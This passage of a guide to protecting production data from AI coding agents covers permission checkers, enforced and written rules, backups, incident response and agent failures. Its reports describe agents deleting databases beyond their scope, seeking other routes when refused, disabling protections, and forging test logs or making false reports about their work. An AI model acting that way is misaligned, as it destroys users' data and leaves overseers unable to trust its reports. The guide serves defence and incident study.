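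In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

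An independent test produced much less favourable results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks. The requests were deliberately incomplete, such as one to delete old files that didn't specify whose. Each checker assessed the actions its own product's agent proposed.

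| Product | Out-of-scope actions it approved | Permitted actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Stronger checking models didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with them. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give detailed verdicts and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

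The two sets of results probably differ because the actions were of different kinds. Anthropic's testers saw commands that would look dangerous anywhere. Yang and colleagues recorded 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as one that lets users delete only their own files. When the researchers added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the three checkers missed 8–26% of the same actions, down from 67–92%.

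The booking company's accident combines both kinds. `DELETE FROM bookings;` looks dangerous, but the product manager asked for a deletion. A checker without information about which address is production could easily treat that request as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Written rules and refused permissions

Lemkin's code freeze was only a request to the model, because nothing checked the agent's commands against it. With permissions, a separate program such as the database checks each command after the model has chosen it and refuses any that aren't allowed, regardless of the model's input or reasoning.

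People who write rules for agents can't easily tell which rules a program will enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public copies of `CLAUDE.md`, the file in which developers leave standing instructions for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching control in the product, depending on how closely the control had to fit. For "Never run `npm publish`", a command that publishes a software package, the user can add a deny rule, and Claude Code then blocks the command before it runs. A rule to run it only for a new release has no matching control, because the control can't detect whether a release is under way. The two rules look alike in the file, with no warning beside the one that lacks a control. Yan counted only Claude Code's own controls, so some of these teams may have enforced their rules by other means.

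The booking company can enforce a code freeze by having an engineer set its deployment pipeline to reject every release until Monday. Only the pipeline and the emergency route can change production, so the freeze applies to both agents and people.

Written rules are still worth the effort, especially precise ones. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the extra sentence in each, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But those sentences came from the test's answer key, and a product manager's instructions will rarely be as complete.

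Telling an agent why a command was refused also helps. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, says that in his experience an agent that lacks permission to delete a database will look for another way to do it, but agents behave much better when the refusal includes an explanation that the deletion would harm production. The booking company's engineer could therefore set the database to refuse the command and the agent program to add the reason.

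### A renamed database in the pipeline

Suppose the product manager asks the agent to replace "bookings" with "reservations" everywhere. The agent changes the website's wording, but it also changes the production database's name in the Terraform files, which describe the company's cloud resources. Some hosting services don't allow a database to be renamed, so Terraform would destroy the database and create an empty one with the new name.

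1. **Proposed change.** The agent opens a pull request with 60 changed lines. One of them replaces `name = "bookings"` with `name = "reservations"`, and it looks like all the others.
2. **Automatic tests.** The pipeline builds a fresh copy of the system, with a database called `reservations`, and fills it with invented records. Every test passes, because the copy never had an older database to lose.
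3. **Review by the owner.** The engineer responsible for the database reads the changed lines. An engineer who knows how the hosting service handles names may stop here, but one who is skimming 60 similar edits may not.
4. **Printed plan.** Terraform prints what it would do. Next to the new name stands `forces replacement`, and the last line reads `Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.`
5. **Release to a small share of users.** The pipeline shows the new website to 5% of visitors and watches for errors. This limits the harm from a broken page, but all visitors share one database, so its deletion affects everyone at once.
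6. **Automatic reversal.** Errors rise, and the pipeline reinstalls the previous version. If it also restores the old Terraform files, Terraform builds another empty database, this time called `bookings`.

Only the printed plan reliably shows the deletion, and it helps only if someone reads it before Terraform acts. The pipeline should attach the plan to the pull request so that the owner sees it alongside the changed lines. The product manager can check it too, because "1 to destroy" is alarming even to someone who has never used Terraform.

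The engineer can also write an automated check that stops the pipeline if the plan would destroy a database, and requires a second engineer's approval to continue. Terraform has a similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject such a plan. But the setting is in the same block of text as the database's description, so an agent that deletes the whole block also removes the protection. It is also safest to save the plan and have the pipeline carry out that exact version, because a new plan might contain steps that nobody approved.

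A plan shows changes to resources but not what the software will do when it runs. The nightly job that deleted unpaid invoices would have appeared in the plan as one harmless-looking addition.

### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 5 March customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon lost 6.3 million orders that day and 120,000 in an earlier failure on 2 March.

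*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a briefing note for an Amazon meeting on 10 March that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon already reviewed code, so the new requirement would have been a separate approval for those changes.

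Amazon says the report of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools is false. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the tool's advice. None of these incidents affected AWS, unlike the Cost Explorer interruption in December.

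Business Insider reported a broader measure, again from internal documents. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems needed two people to review each change, and had to record it in an approval tool and pass automatic checks against Amazon's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". As reported, these requirements depend on the system, not on whether the engineer used AI. Amazon could therefore have tightened approval for everyone on those systems and still be right to deny having a special rule for AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about AI in general, that the outcome matters and not which tools an engineer uses.

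### Senior engineers or automatic checks

Other companies may consider a sign-off rule, whether or not Amazon adopted one. The wiki incident is the best argument for it, because an engineer who has worked on the system for years might notice that a page of documentation is out of date, which an automatic test can't do. Finished changes are also much rarer than permission prompts, so a reviewer can give each one more attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people do read the plans.

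The main argument against the rule is that senior engineers would have too many changes to review, because AI tools let junior engineers produce more changes while the number of senior engineers stays the same. Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. The rule also selects changes by the author's rank and tools, which are weak indicators of what a change can break, since a senior engineer can also rename a database.

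According to the internal documents, the failure on 5 March followed a production change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. A pipeline that rejects any release without a recorded approval would have stopped the change, as long as there was no other way into production. Another approval rule would not have helped if people could skip it too.

Automatic checks don't miss problems through fatigue, but they find only what somebody thought to check for. It makes sense to use them for any rule an engineer can state exactly, such as "no release may destroy a database", and to have people review questions of intent. The best reviewer for those questions is the person who looks after the system, who may not be the most senior. At the booking company, that is the engineer who knows which notes are out of date.

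### Two hundred prompts a day

How well approval protects production depends heavily on what the agent asks about. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent asks the product manager to approve 200 commands a day, and one of them would delete live data. The product manager reads one prompt in ten and approves the rest unread, but always recognises the dangerous prompt if they read it.

The chance of stopping the dangerous command is 20 in 200, or 10%. At one dangerous command a day, about 18 get through in 20 working days. The chance of a five-day week without damage is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000.

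Now suppose the agent asks only before irreversible actions. The product manager gets four requests a day, including the dangerous one, and reads them all.

| Arrangement | Prompts read per day | Chance of stopping the dangerous command |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for everything, read one in ten | 20 | 10% |
| Prompt only for irreversible actions, read them all | 4 | 100% |
| The same, but the sorting wrongly treats one dangerous command in five as reversible | About 4 | 80% |
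| Prompt only for irreversible actions, but still read one in ten | 0.4 | 10% |

Requiring approval only for a shorter list of commands works better than requiring it for every command, even if the commands are sorted poorly, and reviewers have only a fifth as much to read. The list would have to omit nine in ten dangerous commands before it did as badly as prompting for everything.

The last row shows the risk. Fewer prompts help only if people then read them, and the evidence is discouraging. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If the product manager did no better with four prompts a day, about five of every six dangerous commands would still reach the database. Even a rare prompt should therefore not be the only protection for live data.

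Clearer prompts might raise that figure. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could recover from an action. The warning "This deletes 40,000 bookings from the live database and cannot be undone" would probably stop more people than `DELETE FROM bookings;`.

### Free, checked and forbidden actions

The engineer can sort the agent's actions by whether someone could fully undo them within minutes and whether they affect anything outside the agent's own copy of the system.

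| | Affects only the agent's own copy | Affects colleagues or customers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can undo it within minutes | **Free:** edit a page, or empty a development database that has a reset button | **Checked:** release new wording to the website |
| Nobody can undo it | **Checked:** discard a day of unsaved work | **Forbidden:** delete production bookings, or email every customer |

The agent can take actions classed as free without asking. Checked actions that affect only its own copy need only a confirmation prompt or an automatic check, while those that affect colleagues or customers go through the pipeline and need the owner's approval. The agent has no working credentials for forbidden actions, and a person who needs to delete live bookings uses the emergency route. Anthropic grades harm similarly, from 0 for a reversible action in the local workspace, through 7 for deleting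 rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

The engineer has to sort actions by target as well as command, because the same command can belong in different categories. For example, `DELETE FROM bookings;` is allowed in the development copy but forbidden in production. An action can also be irreversible without changing any data, because nobody can take back a password or customer list once an agent has sent it out. If the engineer can't tell where an action belongs, it should go in the stricter category. The agent should not do the sorting, since agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment were barely more cautious when a mistake would affect everyone.

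Non-engineers may find it easier to set such limits by describing the consequences they want to avoid than by listing forbidden commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tries this with people who have no professional software background. Participants write reusable rules in plain language about spending, sending, deleting and access to private information, and the agent asks them only when a rule requires it. The product manager could write "never delete anything customers can see" without knowing what the database is called, but an engineer would still have to turn that rule into a permission.

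## Making mistakes recoverable and responding to them

Some harmful changes will get past both permissions and reviewers. For example, the nightly job that deleted 3,000 unpaid bookings was an approved release that ran exactly as written. The booking company's losses in such a case depend on where it keeps copies of its data and what people do in the first hour.

### Delaying a deletion

Deletion protection is a hosting service setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off. It stops a careless command, but an agent with permission to change the setting may turn it off to finish its task. That permission should belong to a role that neither the agent nor its user has.

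Delayed deletion accepts the command but postpones its effect. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when someone deletes a volume in the dashboard of Railway, PocketOS's hosting company:

1. Railway checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second login step if they have set one up.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
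3. If somebody cancels within that time, it restores the volume.
4. If nobody does, it destroys the volume permanently.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end at six on Sunday evening, and an engineer who doesn't check work email until Monday will be too late.

Neither measure protects the rows inside a database. `DELETE FROM bookings;` empties the table but leaves the volume in place, so the hosting company has no volume deletion to postpone. In *Volume data loss*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer reported that a live app's tables were empty although the volume was healthy. The customer had never set up backups.

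The engineer can build a similar delay into the booking site. The "delete" button then only marks a booking with the date of deletion, the site hides it, and a separate job removes it after 30 days. The site's database login no longer needs permission to delete rows. It can still overwrite them, so an agent using that login could set every price to zero, and only a backup would restore the old prices.

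### Why PocketOS's backups went with the volume

PocketOS's agent deleted one volume, and the backups disappeared with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab explains it slightly differently, saying that the old API call also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, PocketOS could not restore them without Railway's help. A backup kept in the same place as the data is useful if the data is wrong and the volume is intact, but not if one command can delete both.

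Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delays the deletion of backups and is reconsidering the screens where customers create tokens. He adds that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not customers configure their own, but he does not say whether these saved PocketOS's data. Two weeks later, Railway's *Changelog #0290* (2026) announced an early version of continuous recovery, which can restore a database to a chosen moment.

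One remaining gap is that wiping a Railway volume, which empties it without deleting it, also deletes all its backups, according to Railway's documentation page *Backups*. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, a customer who often wiped test volumes, feared wiping a production volume by accident. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a production volume on 7 May, six days after the changelog. The reply explained that the 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes doesn't apply to wiped ones.

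It also pointed out that customers have to turn backups on. Replit's *What's new* (2026) announced daily backups of production databases in September, and these also start only when the user chooses how long to keep them. A founder who has never opened the backup settings probably has no scheduled backups.

### Bookings lost and hours offline

Engineers judge a backup by two measures. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the company can tolerate losing, expressed as time. If it is one hour, the company accepts losing the last hour of changes. The recovery time objective is how long the company can tolerate being offline, from the accident until customers can book again.

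A nightly backup can lose up to a day of changes. Continuous recovery loses far less because the database already writes every change to a log, and a program copies that log to separate storage as it grows. To restore the database, an engineer loads the last full copy and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the deletion. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a version for PostgreSQL that lets an engineer choose any moment within a window of about four weeks. The window starts only with the first full copy after someone turns the feature on, so turning it on after an accident can't undo that accident. If the storage is unreachable for long enough, the program discards part of the log to keep the database running, which shortens the window.

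Suppose the booking company takes 240 bookings a day, or ten an hour, and backs up its data at 02:00. The agent damages the data at 16:00, and someone immediately takes the site offline. Stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials takes half an hour, and checking the restored data and switching over takes an hour. Loading the data takes half an hour from a backup stored in the same place, an hour from one stored elsewhere, and an hour and a half if the company has to replay the log.

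| Arrangement | The agent empties the bookings table | The agent deletes the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup on the same volume | 140 bookings lost, 2 hours offline | All 40,000 lost, with nothing to restore |
| Nightly backup elsewhere | 140 lost, 2.5 hours offline | 140 lost, 2.5 hours offline |
| Continuous recovery, with the log and full copies elsewhere | None lost, 3 hours offline | Usually none lost, 3 hours offline |

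Losing the volume also destroys the backup stored on it, although that backup looks like the best option until then. If staff then needed five minutes to re-enter each booking from payment records and emails, re-entering all 40,000 would take about 3,300 hours. With a three-month-old copy like the one PocketOS fell back on, the company would still lose about 21,600 bookings.

Of the arrangements in the table, continuous recovery takes the longest to restore but loses the least data. It is the only one that meets both objectives if the company can tolerate losing an hour of bookings and being offline for four hours. Hourly backups stored elsewhere would come close, losing up to ten bookings.

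The company also has to decide how long to keep its backups. It took eleven months to notice the loss of the tax table that an engineer had wrongly thought unused, but Railway keeps monthly backups for about three months. Quarterly backups kept for two years would have covered that delay.

### Copies that the agent and its operator cannot delete

A backup gives little protection if the same login can delete both it and the original. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states that, of the three kinds of backup it describes, only exported copies kept off site survive the deletion of a volume or project. However, its worked example stores those copies in the same project as the database, where an agent with a token for the whole account could probably delete them too. The guide also allows storage outside Railway, which is safer.

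The booking company could open an account with another provider and give its nightly job a credential that can add files there but cannot overwrite or delete them. The storage would delete each file after 90 days. Only the founder would have the login that can change these rules, and would keep it off every computer where an agent runs. The engineer would have a separate login that can read the copies to restore them. Even if each copy were 1 GB, storing 90 of them would cost $1.35 a month at the price in Railway's guide.

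The nightly backup job still needs a stored credential, which is often kept in the hosting company's settings. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who broke into Railway in October obtained and decrypted stored settings from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. If the job's credential can only add files, an attacker who steals it cannot use it to delete the backups.

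Keeping a backup with a second provider also protects against the main provider's own mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. The fund had copies in more than one Google region, but the deletion removed those too, and only a backup with a third party saved the data. On 20 May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A Railway customer whose only backups were at Railway would have had to wait for it to come back online before restoring them.

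For a similar reason, a replica does not count as a backup. It copies every change within seconds, including `DELETE FROM bookings;`.

### GitLab's five copies

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the best-documented accident of this kind. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, wiped the company's main database by mistake, with no AI involved.

GitLab ran two database servers, a primary that served the website and a secondary that copied it. Heavy load had broken the copying, and the repair required emptying the secondary's data folder. Late in the evening, after several failed attempts, an engineer began emptying the primary's folder instead, a slip in Reason's terms. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 GB of 300 GB was left, according to GitLab's first account (GitLab, 2017).

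GitLab then went through its copies:

- **The secondary server** was already empty, because engineers had wiped it during the repair.
- **The daily exports** did not exist. The export program was an older version than the database and stopped with an error every time. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature.
- **Disk snapshots at the cloud provider** were off for the database servers, because GitLab assumed that its other backups were enough.
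- **The automatic daily snapshot for staging** worked, but was almost 24 hours old.
- **A manual snapshot for staging** was six hours old. An engineer had happened to take it that afternoon for an unrelated test.

GitLab restored the manual snapshot. Staging ran on cheap, slow disks, so copying the data back took about 18 hours. The company lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the code was stored elsewhere and survived.

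Nobody had tested the backups regularly, because nobody was responsible for them. GitLab then assigned an owner, began hourly snapshots and planned automatic restore tests. It also changed the servers' command prompts to show more clearly which machine an engineer was on. It focused on quick recovery rather than on blocking particular commands, since blocking one command leaves many other ways to lose data. That argument still holds, but an agent that edits web pages doesn't need the powerful access that GitLab's engineers needed for their work, so a company can restrict the agent as well as improve recovery.

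### What to do after an accident, in order

1. **Stop the agent.** Abdelwahab observes that an agent which has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. Closing the laptop is not enough if the agent runs in the cloud, and a command that has already reached the database may continue after the agent stops. The engineer should close the database connection as well.

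2. **Withdraw its credentials.** The engineer cancels them at the database and at each outside service, including any token the agent found for itself. Until the logs show which ones it used, it is safer to cancel everything within its reach.

3. **Keep the logs.** Someone copies the database's log, the hosting company's record of requests and the agent's session record to a place the agent cannot write to. This comes before any restart, because temporary machines often delete their files when they shut down. A snapshot of the damaged database is worth keeping too.

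4. **Restore to a separate copy.** Restoring over the original destroys evidence and any good data added since the accident. If the company discovers the 3,000 missing invoice bookings after a week, going back to the old database would erase about 1,680 newer bookings. With a separate copy, the engineer can take out just the missing 3,000 and add them to the live database. Railway's continuous recovery works this way by default. The restored copy's settings contain a key that can also write to the archive of logs, however, so no agent should have access to them.

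5. **Check the copy.** The engineer compares the number of bookings with the last known figure, and someone from the front desk looks up a few recent customers. Scheduled emails stay off until this is finished. GitLab also raised its record numbers by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse numbers from the lost hours. The booking company would need to do the same, because 140 customers may hold confirmations with booking numbers that the restored database considers free.

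6. **Switch over.** The engineer points the website to the restored database and makes a test booking. The damaged database stays untouched for a few weeks.

7. **Tell those affected.** The company contacts the 140 customers, whom it can identify from payments and confirmation emails, before they arrive to find no room. In the EU and the UK, losing customers' personal data can count as a breach that the company must report to the regulator within 72 hours, even if nobody stole it. GitLab published its working notes and streamed the recovery live. The notes included the engineer's name, with the engineer's consent, but GitLab decided to remove names in future.

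A founder without engineering experience can do the first step alone and should not wait for help. The later steps are much easier if someone has already written down the logins and phone numbers and stored them outside the system that might fail.

### Why the agent's account is not evidence

People naturally ask the agent what it did. The model generates its answer from the text of the conversation, like all its output, and the answer may be wrong.

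Al Hasan and Biswas found that in 86 of their 547 failures, an agent reported an action or an investigation without evidence of having done it. In 53 cases an agent forged evidence, such as a fake test log. One agent caused a crash and then produced a false history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. In 50 cases an agent confidently presented flawed or untested work, including code it called ready for production that contained 16 serious security holes.

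False reports can make the situation sound worse than it is, as well as better. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. A false report of success is probably more dangerous during a recovery, because the company may reopen the site on an incomplete database or delete the damaged one.

An AI agent's apology or confession is generated text, and a model can produce one whether or not it describes what led to the damaging command. PocketOS's agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying", as Computing quotes it. The agent that deleted Baude's lecture notes blamed "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Futurism considers Crane's account not wholly reliable because it leans heavily on the agent's explanation of its own behavior. An apology also doesn't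 make a repeat less likely, because a new session normally starts without it and with the same access.

The agent's answer can still provide leads. If it mentions a token or a file, the engineer can look for it in the hosting company's records. The engineer should rely on logs the agent could not write to, and rerun a test rather than accept results the agent pasted into a message.

### An acceptance test for the whole set-up

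The booking company can test its arrangements in about a day, before it gives an agent to a non-engineer and again whenever it adds a connector or changes its hosting.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted false credentials.** The engineer puts a production password that opens nothing in an old script and a settings file, then tries to log in with it | An alert naming the machine reaches a person within ten minutes | No alert, or one that goes to a mailbox nobody reads |
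| **Harmless deletion.** The engineer creates an empty table called `delete_me` in production, then tries to delete it from the development environment | Every attempt fails, the table is still there, and a log shows each attempt | The table disappears, or no log shows who tried |
| **Timed restore.** A colleague who did not set up the backups restores one to a separate copy | The copy meets both recovery objectives, and its contents match production at the time of the backup | The backup is missing, too old or too slow to load, or only the engineer knows the password |
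| **Log of near misses.** Staff record every blocked command, false alarm and mistake caught in review | Each entry names what stopped the damage and what the company changed | The log is empty after a month of use, or the same entry keeps returning |

Once the alert works, the company leaves the false password in place. If an agent later tries it during an ordinary task, the company learns that the agent can reach a file it should not see and will use what it finds there. If network rules block the attempt before it reaches production, the program that blocked it has to send the alert.

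An engineer should personally type the deletion command, using each credential and connector in the development environment. If an agent is asked to run the command and declines, that shows only that the model was cautious this time. The engineer should also try to delete an empty volume through the hosting company's API, because database permissions don't apply there.

During the timed restore, the colleague records how long it takes and how old the backup is. Railway calls these the real recovery time and recovery point, as opposed to the ones a company hopes for. The colleague should work without any login to the production account, since an accident or attack may have made that account unusable. GitLab would have failed this test as soon as someone opened the storage for its daily exports, which was empty.

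The log of near misses depends on people reporting their own. The product manager who nearly approved "1 to destroy" will report it only if the last person who reported a near miss was thanked. The case Salomon and colleagues describe, in which two agents dropped scratch tables in production, would belong in the log even though nobody lost anything. If the log stays empty while agents run hundreds of commands a day, people are most likely not reporting near misses.
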